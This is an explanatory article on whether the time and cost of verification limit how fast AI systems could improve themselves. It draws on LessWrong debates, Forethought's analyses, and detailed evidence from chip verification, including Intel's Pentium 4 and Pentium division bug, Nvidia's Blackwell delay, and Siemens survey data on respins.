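# Verification cost as a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement

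## What is the argument that verification limits self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a successor better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts instead with an AI only slightly better than its makers at AI design, and raises the possibility that the gains shrink with each round until the process levels off.

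Shrinking gains are one reason to expect AI self-improvement to be slow, and the need for verification is another. An AI that changes its own software or hardware has to find out whether the change works before it builds on it, which takes time and money. Some writers think verification would limit the speed of the process more than any shortage of ideas would.

### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from Good's statement and distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. AI could write better AI software. It could take over research and design at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that each chip computes more. Or AI and robots could build more factories, which would make more chips.

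| Loop | What AI would improve | Main delay, on Forethought's estimate | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data, refinements after training | About three months to train a new leading model, much less for fine-tuning | Whether the changed system is really better |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing techniques | Months to bring a technique into factories, many months to print a stock of chips | Whether the design does what it should, in simulation and in silicon |
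| Chip production | The number of factories and chips | Years to build a factory | Whether the plant turns out working chips |

The table lists delays in building, but these include some of the time spent checking. Training a large model is the surest test of the ideas that went into it, and the first batch of a new chip is as much a test of the design as a product. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. It puts chip technology after software partly because hardware experiments happen in the physical world, which makes automatic feedback harder to get.

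Verification mostly affects a self-improvement loop's generation time, which is the time from one improved system to the next. Whether the loop accelerates at all is a separate question that depends on the returns to research. Forethought tests for acceleration by asking whether doubling research inputs more than doubles the output. Its central estimate for software is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A loop could pass that test and still run slowly if each generation includes a long wait.

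### Proposing and checking

Proposing a change and establishing that it works can take very different amounts of time and resources. In engineering, verification means establishing that a design or a change meets its specification, the statement of what the system should do. *Week 13*, a set of Harvard course notes on chip design (Reddi and Tschand, 2024), gives the example of checking that a chip multiplies when a program sends it a multiply instruction. Validation means establishing that the finished product meets the real need, which the specification may have missed. A chip that multiplies correctly but runs its buyers' programs too slowly has passed verification and failed validation.

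This vocabulary fits AI software badly because nobody has a full specification of a good language model. People in the field use "verification" more loosely, to mean establishing that a change is an improvement. A benchmark then serves as the specification, and a model can pass verification but fail validation by scoring higher without being more useful. The checker is whatever determines that a change is good enough to keep, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a benchmark, a person or another AI.

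### The premises

Writers have put the argument in several forms. Most of them fit this outline:

1. Changes to complex systems often fail.
2. A fault that nobody catches is costly, or corrupts later steps.
3. Checking takes time or money that more intelligence does not remove.
4. Therefore checking sets the pace of improvement.

The chip industry records how often changes fail. According to Stanford's *Conclusions and Bigger Picture*, a set of slides on hardware verification, critical bugs reach the first manufactured version in more than 85% of projects, even though verification takes over half the effort. Surveys of respins, the extra manufacturing rounds needed to fix such bugs, are direct evidence on premise 1 for chips. They are weaker evidence about AI software, where a failed change may waste only an experiment.

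The harm from a missed fault (premise 2) also depends on the loop. Reddi and Tschand recount that a division bug in the Pentium processor cost Intel $475 million. In *Why hardware development is hard*, Luu observes that programmers can fix small bugs on the spot, and that a software team whose full test suite takes a day to run is unusually serious about testing. He compares hardware to shipbuilding, where a minor fix takes days or weeks and a fundamental flaw can set a project back half a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

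Software can still suffer from the other half of premise 2, the corruption of later steps. Suppose each accepted change independently has a 5% chance of introducing a hidden fault. After twenty changes, the chance that the system has no faults is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. These figures are illustrative, and later tests would catch some of the faults. But in a self-improving system that skips its checks, hidden faults accumulate in proportion to the number of changes, here about one for every twenty. A fault in the part of the system that checks changes can also let further faults through.

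The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Checking can be slow because a physical process has a fixed duration, because a computation is very large, or because few people are competent to judge the result. Intelligence does little to shorten a physical process. It can shrink a computation by finding a cleverer test or replacing tests with a proof, and it might end the shortage of judges if AI judges were good enough to trust. The effort required for formal proofs, the theorems about what no program can decide, and the record of AI in chip verification are all evidence about this premise.

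The premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. Checking sets the pace only if no other step is slower and each change has to wait until the previous one has been checked. A developer with enough computers can test a thousand independent changes at the same time, so the wait for each one matters much less, even though it is no shorter. The conclusion also depends on developers choosing to wait, and a company in a race may prefer to build on a change it has only partly checked. Models of feedback loops with a fixed delay and evidence about how companies behave under competition are both relevant to whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

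### Intel's computers, 2008 to 2012

An early version of the argument came out of a dispute about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Some people held that Moore's law was already a case of recursive self-improvement, because engineers design chips on computers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that better computers did little to speed up progress in chips. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagined Intel's engineers confined to computers from 1998, and then the same engineers with machines from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that the doubling time would move from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers and to seventeen with the newer ones.

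For contrast, Yudkowsky described researchers who run as software on the chips they design. Their first eighteen months of work double the speed of the chips. The next eighteen months they experience therefore take nine calendar months, and the eighteen after that take four and a half. The total never passes thirty-six calendar months, however many doublings follow. In his continuous version, computer speed grows as e^y, where y is the research time the researchers have experienced. Since y advances at the speed of the computers, dy/dt = e^y, and the solution y = −ln(C − t) goes to infinity at a finite time C.

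To get this curve, Yudkowsky had to assume that the researchers' sensors and manipulators speed up along with their thinking. He stated this assumption openly, and wrote that if sensors and manipulators were the scarce resource, their rate of progress should replace chip speed in the equation. A test that takes a fixed number of calendar months is the extreme case, because it never speeds up.

Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him, and Jed Harris did so in the comments on the post. Harris had worked at Intel, including two years in the area that develops manufacturing processes. He wrote that more computing power brought faster progress, and that the relation was probably close to linear. When engineers shrink a design, the physics changes in ways they cannot entirely predict, so they depend on simulation. Intel also could not easily replace fast processors with a larger number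 of slow ones, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and harder to change.

When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make the design cycle hundreds of times faster. Developing a new manufacturing process takes a lot of physical experiment, much of which would go no faster, so he conservatively assumed that extra computing would not help there at all. Yudkowsky said he had not known that Intel relied so heavily on physics simulations.

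Later commenters summarised Harris as holding that each chip generation needs long simulation on the previous generation's machines, however intelligent the designers are. What he wrote both supports and weakens this argument. If simulation time falls in proportion to computing power, faster chips also shorten the simulations needed to design their successors. Design cycles then stay long only because the designs grow more complex. Harris reported that this had happened, with cycles staying about as long as before while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Physical experimentation, which he covered in a couple of sentences, is his better evidence for a lasting limit on speed.

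Faster computers do not make every method of checking practical, either. Another participant in the same comments noted that a complete test of a 128-bit interface would take 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) trials. At a billion trials a second, that would take about 10^22 years. Engineers therefore have to select which cases to test, or reason about the design in general terms.

Two years later, the LessWrong member rwallace (2010) generalized the link between chips and the computers that design them, arguing in *The Curve of Capability* that each doubling of resources brings roughly the same increase in capability. In chip design, for example, designing each generation in a given time takes twice the computing power that the last one did. Under this rule, self-improvement gives steady exponential growth and no explosion. In replies to critics, rwallace relied on a general form of Amdahl's law, under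 which speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If a task is 5% of the work, even an infinite speed-up of it saves only 5% of the time.

Verification is an obvious candidate for the part that stays slow, though the post discusses diminishing returns in general and does not single it out. One critic replied that diminishing returns are a rough empirical pattern, not a law, and that economists had found increasing returns in many new technologies. A developer of chip-design software came closer to the verification argument than the post did, reporting in the same discussion that the running time of such software was a major bottleneck in designing the next generation of computers.

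Two commenters on LessWrong returned to Harris's claim in May 2012. One compared the simulation and logic checking of a chip to waiting for code to compile. A programmer who thought and typed much faster would gain only up to a point, before having to wait for the next compile-and-test cycle. The other commenter did not believe that simulation held Intel back. Chips had kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising exponentially, so this commenter argued that the simulations must be able to run in parallel rather than depend on a single very fast processor. Intel could therefore buy more computers to speed them up. Since the company apparently did not spend heavily on them, the bottleneck was probably elsewhere.

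In reply, a commenter pointed to cost. If a typical engineer spends, say, 30% of the day waiting for simulations, that limits how much faster simulation is worth to the company, and machines twice as fast will be on sale in a year or two anyway. The commenter added that Nvidia did buy expensive dedicated emulators, which imitate a chip before it is built.

Neither of them had figures for Intel's spending or for the share of a chip project that goes to verification, so they did not resolve their dispute about Intel. More usefully, the sceptic distinguished Intel's situation from that of an AI. Intel's employees work at human speed, so simulations would have to be very slow to hold them up. The sceptic granted that if AI replaced those employees, simulations would probably become the bottleneck, but would still allow roughly a twelvefold speed-up. So even if a company working at human speed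 does not wait for its checks, a much faster designer might have to.

A separate LessWrong thread debated whether a very intelligent designer would need simulation. One side held that nobody can be sure what a graphics chip with three billion transistors will do without simulating it and finally building it. The other side expected a superintelligence to choose designs it could prove correct, and offered $10 for any input that would break a short list-summing program that its author had never run. A third commenter supplied a list that loops back on itself, so the addition never ends. The program's author answered that a more careful specification would have ruled out such lists. The exchange gives some support to both sides, since nobody had to run the program to find the flaw, but the flaw was in the specification, which a proof of the program would not have covered.

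The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the physical version of the argument against what he called "thinkism". He granted that a simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but argued that people still have to test the simulation against real cells, which still run at their normal speed.

### Cheap generation, scarce verification

Christian Catalini, an economist and research scientist at MIT Sloan, makes a more general version of the argument with Hui and Wu in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that as AI pushes the cost of any measurable task towards zero, the limit on growth shifts from intelligence to "human verification bandwidth", the capacity of people to validate and audit what the machines produce. This claim differs from Harris's and Kelly's because the scarce input is human attention. An AI checker that people had good reason to trust would relax this limit,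 but it would not shorten an experiment that takes six months.

Catalini's *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* applies the idea to self-improvement. He wrote the essay the day after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, when by his account Claude already wrote over 80% of the company's code and ran its experiments. He argues that AI can combine ideas from distant fields with almost no effort, but that most such combinations are worthless and a few are worth a great deal. Until someone checks them, no one can tell the valuable ones from the rest, so any one of them is worth only the average, which is close to nothing. A self-improvement loop compounds only if each idea passes a check before the next one builds on it.

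Catalini argues that the difficulty of checking an idea depends on the field rather than the idea itself. His example of easy checking is a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the accepted conjecture using tools from algebraic number theory, and other mathematicians could build on the result at once because a proof is either valid or not. A clinical trial, by contrast, takes years to produce a result. Catalini expects rapid compounding in mathematics and software, but expects the self-improvement loop to stall in business strategy and much of frontier science.

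Catalini puts AI research itself on the fast side, as a field that is "instantly benchmarked, self-grading", so his economic argument exempts the software loop from the slowdown. That exemption is open to doubt because a benchmark score, though quick to get, shows only how well the model does on that benchmark, and someone still has to produce the model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the sceptic's case that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and these use computing power however many AI researchers there are to design them. Forethought's own conclusion is closer to Catalini's, with a good chance that computing power does not slow a software explosion until its late stages.

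Catalini sees one general way out of the verification bottleneck. He thinks it would vanish if AI models of the world became realistic enough to stand in for real trials, because computing costs would then replace the friction of the physical world. Harris's account of Intel is a reason for caution about that conclusion. Chip designers already did much of their checking in simulation, on computers that kept getting faster, but their design cycles had not become shorter.

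## How is a chip checked before and after it is made?

Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* describes in unusual detail how Intel checked a commercial processor. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, far fewer than a current AI chip, but chip projects still go through much the same stages. Intel's engineers began writing the design in late 1996 and sent it for manufacture in December 1999. Intel approved the chip for sale ten months later.

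### Simulation

A chip project starts with a specification, which for a processor lists the instructions it must obey and what each one does. Engineers then write the design in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. The Pentium 4 took more than a million lines of RTL code. A software simulator works out from this code what the circuit would do, one tick at a time.

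Engineers test the design with a testbench, which is code that supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. A testbench for an adder can do the sum itself, but the right answer for a whole processor is less clear. Reddi and Tschand point out that specifications are often ambiguous, so a mismatch may come from a fault in the design, in the specification or in someone's reading of it. Intel's testbenches also had a significant number of bugs. In one case Intel avoided the need for a separate answer by running the same tests with the design's power-saving circuits on and off, and looking for any clock cycle in which the two runs differed.

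Intel relied heavily on what is now called constrained-random testing, in which programs generate tests at random within limits that engineers set to keep the inputs legal and make awkward situations come up often. Nobody knows in advance which situations random tests will produce, so engineers also measure coverage, the share of a list of situations that the tests have produced. For the Pentium 4, Intel listed almost 2.5 million situations inside single units and more than 250,000 between units. By the end, its tests had produced almost 90% of those inside units and 75% of those between them. Roughly 300,000 listed situations had not been produced by any test, though some may have been impossible to reach.

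Coverage figures can also show what the tests miss. Intel wrote over 12,000 new tests of the processor's instructions and found that they used less than 10% of the paths through its microcode, the built-in program that breaks complex instructions into simple steps. The test writers had avoided operations that take many cycles, such as page faults, because the simulator was slow. When they added these operations to the tests, they found several bugs.

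On Intel's better computers of the time, the model of the whole chip ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles a second. Several thousand computers ran simulations day and night, and by tapeout, the handing over of the finished design for manufacture, they had completed 238 billion cycles. A 1 GHz chip does that many in about four minutes. (Bentley wrote two minutes, which is a slip.)

Simulators are very slow compared with the chips they imitate. *Stop Paying by the Letter* (Keller and Kumar, 2026) measured two sets of tests that Google runs on a recent chip with many processors. The median test in one set used 5.56 hours of computer time to simulate 2.9 milliseconds of the chip's operation, which is about seven million times slower than the chip. All 858 tests together took 5,022 hours of computer time and covered about 2.4 seconds of operation, based on the published totals.

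Google runs these tests in parallel, so the median test in the slower set finishes in under seven hours. Buying more computers works well for separate tests, as the sceptic about Intel argued in 2012, but less well within a single test, because each clock cycle depends on the one before. *GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared simulators on XiangShan, a large open-source processor. Its averages imply that Verilator, a widely used simulator, ran only about three times as fast with eight threads of computation as with one.

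Engineers can also cut wasted simulation time. On Google's chip, simulating the printing of one line of diagnostic text took between 38 seconds and seven minutes of computer time. Keller and Kumar moved the text formatting out of the simulated chip, which saved 26% of the computer time across all the tests. The change also exposed a timing fault in the chip's software. Six processors were updating the same register without coordinating, and the slow printing had hidden the problem.

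### Why nobody tests every case

A block with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, because each added bit doubles the number. With 266 bits, that is about 10^80 states, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reddi and Tschand estimate that a simple 32-bit processor with a kilobyte of cache has about 2^10,000 states. A computer that had checked a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 2^88. Many of the processor's states can never occur in practice, but the rest are still far too many for a computer to check one by one.

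Inputs cause the same problem even in a block with no memory. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 combinations, about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take one machine 585 years, or a million machines about five hours. Two 64-bit inputs have 2^128 combinations, as many as the 128-bit interface from the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. At the same rate, a million machines would need about 10^16 years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe. Computers a thousand times faster would let engineers test only about ten more bits in the same time.

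Engineers' effort grows much more slowly than this, partly because they divide the design. Ten blocks with 20 bits of memory each have about 10 million states in total if engineers check them one at a time, but up to 2^200 if they check them together. Intel split the Pentium 4 into six clusters and gave each its own testbench. Tests on the clusters exposed 3,411 faults, and tests on the whole chip exposed another 2,398. Dividing the design helped a great deal, but about 40% of the faults found by testing turned up only when the clusters ran together.

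Reuse also saves work. The Pentium 4 inherited many microcode algorithms from the earlier Pentium Pro, and microcode's share of the faults fell from over 30% on the older chip to under 14%. But changes elsewhere in a design can break the parts it reuses. In Intel's study of the faults' causes, 9.3% arose when a designer changed the logic or microcode, usually to fix another fault or a timing problem, and overlooked some of the places the change affected. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after each fix.

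Engineers can also reduce the work through abstraction, which means leaving out detail that does not affect the question. For example, an engineer checking whether a queue delivers messages in order can try a few distinct messages instead of every possible 64-bit message, provided the circuit treats all messages alike.

For the rest, engineers test a sample of inputs. If an operation takes two 64-bit inputs, they might sort the values of each into ten kinds, such as zero, the largest value and small negative numbers, and test every pairing of kinds. That gives 100 cases instead of 2^128, but it can miss a fault that affects only a few values within one kind. The Pentium 4 design had a multiplication fault that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. At a billion attempts a second, finding it would take about 16,000 years on average. Intel found it before sending the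 design to be manufactured by using mathematical proof, which covers every case.

The computer time needed for each simulated cycle grows roughly in proportion to the size of the design. The largest processor that Chen and colleagues tested had about 630 times as many circuit elements as the smallest, and Verilator simulated it about 1,000 times more slowly, at 0.9 kHz compared with 900 kHz. They found that fewer than 5% of the elements in the large processor were active in a typical cycle. Their own simulator avoids needless work on the inactive elements, and this and other improvements let it start Linux on the large processor seven times faster than Verilator. Engineers choose how many cycles to run, and they stop when they have met their targets or run out of time.

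### Emulators and prototypes

Simulation is too slow to run a chip's real software, which may need billions of cycles just to start. Engineers therefore load the RTL into an emulator, which is hardware they can configure to behave like the design. The emulator runs many parts of the circuit at once, while a simulator calculates most of them in turn. Siemens' *Hardware-assisted verification through the years with Veloce* reports that an emulated design runs at about 1 to 2 MHz.

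A prototype built from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users can rewire, runs faster still. In a press release from Synopsys (2025), which makes such systems, an Nvidia vice president reported reaching 50 MHz. The table compares these speeds with a 1 GHz chip.

| Method | Clock speed | Time to run one second of a 1 GHz chip's work | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a whole large chip | About 0.14 to 0.9 kHz | 13 to 80 days | Those that appear only in long runs or with real software |
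| Emulation | 1 to 2 MHz | 8 to 17 minutes | Signal delays, electrical and manufacturing faults |
| FPGA prototype | Tens of MHz, up to about 50 | 20 seconds or more | The same, and engineers see less of what happens inside |
| The finished chip | 1 GHz | 1 second | Rare cases, and faults whose causes are hard to observe |

The faster methods are harder to use. Engineers can see every signal in a simulated design, as Chen and colleagues note, while prototypes offer few tools for finding the cause of a failure. Emulators make this easier but are extremely expensive. Cadence (2019), which sells all three kinds of tool, says that teams within a company compete for emulators. Rahman, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification*, add that engineers may have to divide a large design carefully among several FPGAs. Engineers often find a failure with a faster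 method, then switch to a slower one to work out the cause.

Even an emulator can be too slow for an AI chip. Schirrmeister and De Schutter (2026), in *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification*, write that tuning a chip for particular AI workloads takes quadrillions of cycles. They work for Synopsys and have an interest in making the task sound large. But just one quadrillion cycles would take 32 years on one emulator at 1 MHz, about eight months on a 50 MHz prototype and twelve days on a 1 GHz chip. Companies have to split this work across many machines, run only selected parts of it or wait for the real chip.

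Emulation reproduces what the logic does in each cycle, but not how long a signal takes to cross a wire. It also predicts power use poorly. According to Siemens, power estimates from RTL come within about 15% of the real chip's power use. Estimates from the later gate-level design come within about 5%, but by then it is too late for major changes.

### Tapeout and the first chips

Before tapeout, software translates the RTL into logic gates and then into a physical layout. Engineers can prove that the gates behave the same way as the RTL. They also check that signals will arrive on time and that the factory can make the shapes in the layout. These checks use models of the manufacturing process, but the real process varies. Reddi and Tschand warn that interference between neighbouring wires, or variation from one chip to the next, can break behaviour that engineers had verified in the RTL.

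The factory then makes a set of masks, the patterned plates it uses to print the chip's layers on silicon wafers. TechNode (2025), relaying a Reuters report on OpenAI's first chip, put the cost of a typical tapeout at tens of millions of dollars and the time to a finished chip at about six months. The cost figure does not separate the masks from other expenses. A customer can shorten part of the wait by paying extra for faster manufacture.

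Testing is much faster once the first chips arrive. A working Pentium 4 could run more cycles in its first four minutes than Intel had simulated in the whole project. The first packaged chips came back in January 2000, about a month after tapeout, and Intel spent most of the next nine months testing and correcting them before it approved the design for sale. Bentley called the ten months from tapeout to approval a company record for a new processor design of this type. He credited the earlier checks, because of which the first chips worked well enough to start operating systems and engineers could go straight to the deeper faults.

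It is hard to see what happens inside a real chip, however. If a fault appears after one second of operation, its cause may be a billion cycles into the run, and a simulator running at the speed of Google's would take about 80 days to reach it. Engineers look for a shorter sequence that triggers the same fault, or repeat the run on an emulator. Factories also test every copy of a chip, but they are looking for manufacturing defects rather than faults in the design, which every copy shares.

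Manufacturing takes up a larger share of the schedule as design gets faster. OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip with Broadcom and went from initial design to tapeout in nine months, using its own AI models to speed up parts of the work (OpenAI, 2026). Manufacturing typically takes another six months, so a first chip would take fifteen months in total. If AI cut the nine months of design to one, the first chip would still take seven months, so a ninefold speed-up in design would only about halve the total.

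### What a missed fault costs

Companies can work around some faults by changing the software that runs on the chip. Other faults require a respin. After engineers find the cause, they correct the design and repeat the earlier tests, and then the factory makes new masks and chips. By TechNode's figures, a complete respin costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months, on top of the time needed to find the fault. A respin that changes only some of the masks, such as those for the wiring, can be cheaper and quicker. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Schirrmeister says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

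Lost or delayed sales can cost more than the respin itself, and a fault that reaches customers can cost even more. The best-known example of such a fault is in the Pentium, which Intel released in 1993.

#### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium worked out each division two bits at a time. At each step it looked up an estimate of the next digit in a table of 2,048 entries, and later steps corrected small errors in the estimate. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. When a division used one of them, the error was too large for later steps to correct. This happened for about one in nine billion values.

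Intel blamed a faulty script that had left five entries out of the chip's table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's transistors under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of which had no effect. It traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. If Intel's explanation were right, comparing the table with its definition would have exposed the fault in 2,048 steps, but if the definition was wrong, the comparison would have found nothing, and someone would have had to work out the correct values independently.

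Intel had emulated the Pentium before manufacture, which it described as an industry first. It used 14 emulation machines, three of them for the floating-point unit that does division, and expected speeds of hundreds of kilohertz. At such speeds, emulation was unlikely to expose the fault. If an emulator ran at 300 kHz and took 30 cycles per division, it would need roughly ten days of nothing but random divisions to produce one faulty result, and the testbench would have to check every answer. A real Pentium at 60 MHz would produce one in about 75 minutes.

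Intel's own tests found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his work on prime numbers and wrote to computer magazines. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. After IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12, Intel relented and offered everyone a replacement. Intel's 1994 annual report lists the $475 million cost as a pretax charge for replacing and writing off the flawed chips. That is many times the cost of a respin, and some of it probably came from how Intel handled the complaints.

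#### Nvidia's Blackwell

Thirty years later, a design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips without making them compute wrongly. In early August 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report from The Information, which cited two unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its servers. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed a change to the chip's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. Chief executive Jensen Huang said the change did not require altering the chip's functions, Quartz reported.

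Accounts of the delay differ. Quartz reported that Huang had promised shipments in the second quarter, but Nvidia shipped only samples then and moved the start of volume production to the fourth. Fortune (2024) judged that the new date was still just within Nvidia's announced plan to ship in the second half of the year. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in that fourth quarter. If the flaw delayed three months of such sales, a tapeout costing tens of millions of dollars would be at most a few per cent of their value. Much of the revenue would have been postponed rather than lost, since Nvidia said demand was well above supply.

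In October, Huang said that the chip "was functional" but that a design flaw had made the yield low, and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard. Nvidia had checked the design with emulators and FPGA prototypes from Cadence. These machines run a chip's logic, which by Huang's account worked. They do not reproduce the factory process, so faster emulation would probably not have caught the flaw. Nvidia could measure the yield only after its manufacturer, TSMC, made actual chips.

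## How much effort does chip verification take, and how often do chips need a respin?

The Pentium and Blackwell faults are well known because they were expensive, so they are a poor guide to how often chip projects go wrong. The best figures come from Siemens EDA, Siemens' chip-design software business. It has surveyed chip engineers with the Wilson Research Group since 2007, usually every two years. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, writes up the results.

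The *2026 Functional Verification Study* from Verification Academy, Siemens' training site, covers 320 participants who worked on custom chips and 284 who worked on programmable ones (FPGAs). Only 5% of the custom-chip group reported reaching production without a respin (first-silicon success), down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took an average of 49% of project time on custom chips and 51% on programmable ones, and most projects were behind schedule.

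Engineers can load a corrected design into an FPGA, so instead of asking about respins for these chips, Siemens asks about bugs that reach production. In 2026, 98% of the FPGA participants who answered reported at least one non-trivial bug that reached production.

### Where the effort goes

Verification takes about half of a chip project's effort on average, but the share varies widely. In *Part 8*, a Siemens post on the 2022 survey, Foster explains that projects at the low end mostly assemble already verified blocks, while those at the high end often contain a lot of new design. An AI that heavily redesigned its chips in each generation would probably be nearer the high end.

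The average share has changed little. Foster's slides, *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020), give it as 57% for custom chips in 2014, 54% in 2016, 53% in 2018 and 56% in 2020. Designs grew a great deal in those years, and Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* called the steady share remarkable.

Companies had also hired more people to do the checking. The average custom-chip project had 4.8 verification engineers at its peak in 2007 and 11.4 in 2020, while the number of designers rose only from 7.8 to 10.3. Nearly all of the growth in verification teams came before 2014, when they already averaged 11.0. (An article on SemiWiki about a talk by Foster reports a 144% rise in verification engineers from 2014 to 2022, but that figure fits the growth since 2007.)

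By 2022, projects had about one verification engineer per designer, and processor projects often had five per designer. Designers spent 49% of their time on verification. With equal numbers of each, verification would take about three-quarters of the team's time, so "half of project time" understates the labour. This estimate is rough because the two groups may peak at different points in a project. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), Foster recommends devoting 60–70% of engineering effort to verification.

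Larger designs need bigger verification teams, but not in proportion to their size. In 2020, custom-chip projects with under a million logic gates had an average of 4.7 verification engineers at their peak, and those with over 80 million gates had 17.6. The larger projects therefore had less than four times the staff for at least 80 times the gates. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* gives a rule of thumb that verification complexity grows roughly as the square of design complexity. By that rule, a design 80 times larger would be 6,400 times harder to verify. If the rule is right, reuse, better methods and more computing must make up nearly all the difference. Headcount leaves out computing costs. Gate counts probably overstate how much new design there is to check, because a large chip often contains many copies of the same block.

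Verification engineers spend most of their time on work that a more capable AI might speed up. In 2020, those working on custom chips spent 41% of their time debugging, 24% writing tests and running simulations, 19% building testbenches and 13% planning tests. By 2024, debugging had risen to 47%, according to *Verification is eating the schedule*, a blog post by Sigasi, which sells tools for chip designers.

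In the 2012 LessWrong dispute about Intel, one commenter supposed that engineers might spend 30% of the day waiting for simulations. That looks high for verification engineers, since the 24% figure also includes time spent writing tests. But engineers can do other work while a simulation runs, so simulations could delay a project considerably even if they take up little of the engineers' time.

### How many respins, and for what faults

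The survey counts "spins", the rounds of manufacture a chip needs before production, so a project with three spins has had two respins. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports only that the overwhelming majority of projects needed several spins. Siemens gives the full breakdown only to registered members of its training site.

From 2012 to 2018, fewer projects succeeded on the first spin and more succeeded on the second, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. Discussing the 2024 survey results, Schirrmeister of Synopsys told the same publication that 50% of projects "do a second round". If he meant that half succeeded on the second spin, about 36% needed three or more.

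Many companies plan for respins. Aycinena (2014) quotes one industry speaker who told developers to expect about 2.5 revisions before a chip earned revenue. In the same article, Intel's Ashu Bakhle says it is economically desirable to have one or two versions that change every layer, plus a couple that change only the metal wiring. The survey's answers range from one spin to seven or more and do not separate a small wiring fix from a complete redesign. The survey therefore counts a chip that ships after one planned wiring change as a first-silicon failure, the same as a chip with a fundamental flaw.

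Logic errors are the most common reason for a respin. According to SemiWiki, they contributed to about half of the failures in the 2022 survey. Respondents can name several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Other causes have become more important over time. In 2018, logic and clocking faults were less common than in 2012, and the fall in first-silicon success came from signals that arrived too early or too late, voltage drops, and faults where digital circuits meet analog ones, which handle continuously varying signals rather than ones and zeros. Faults in tuning analog circuits then rose sharply in 2020. Foster suspected an anomaly, but in Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) he reports that the same thing happened in 2022. The problem affected almost every generation of manufacturing technology, and nearly half of designs with under a million gates had a respin because of analog faults.

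Digital simulation would miss many of these faults, however fast it ran. It would also miss some logic errors, because the specification itself can be wrong. In 2022, design errors were the leading root cause of logic faults, but engineers also often complained of changing, incomplete or incorrect specifications. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins in the 2024 survey to "design errors due to changes in the spec". Earlier surveys list design errors and specification changes as separate answers, so his figure probably does not measure the share of respins caused by specification problems.

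### Why the old and new figures do not join up

Foster has often said that first-silicon success has historically been about 30%. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that it stayed between 30% and 33% from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when it was 26%. The participant numbers below include FPGA engineers, while the other columns cover only custom chips.

| Year | Participants | How Siemens recruited them | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | Share of project time on verification |
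|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 527 | Industry lists | 30–33% | 67% | – |
| 2014 | 1,886 | Industry lists | 30–33% | – | 57% |
| 2016 | 1,738 | Industry lists | 30–33% | 69% | 54% |
| 2018 | 1,205 | Industry lists | 26% | – | 53% |
| 2020 | 1,492 | Industry lists | 32% | 68% | 56% |
| 2022 | 980 | Industry lists | 24% | 66% | – |
| 2024 | 597 | Sample provider | 14.4% | 75% | – |
| 2026 | 604 | Sample provider | 5% | Most | 49% |

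Siemens changed how it found survey participants partway through the period, so the fall in the success column from 32% to 5% shouldn't be read as one steep decline. Until 2022 it used industry lists, including the membership of its own Verification Academy. In 2024 it switched to a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the switch as measurements of the same population. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may know of problems that an engineer testing one block never sees.

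Some questions in the 2024 survey also had many missing answers. If the question about spins was one of them, and people whose chips had failed were more likely to skip it, then 14.4% is too high and the later fall is overstated. The opposite bias is equally possible. In 2026, most questions were missing 0% to 5% of answers, and the worst was missing about 10%.

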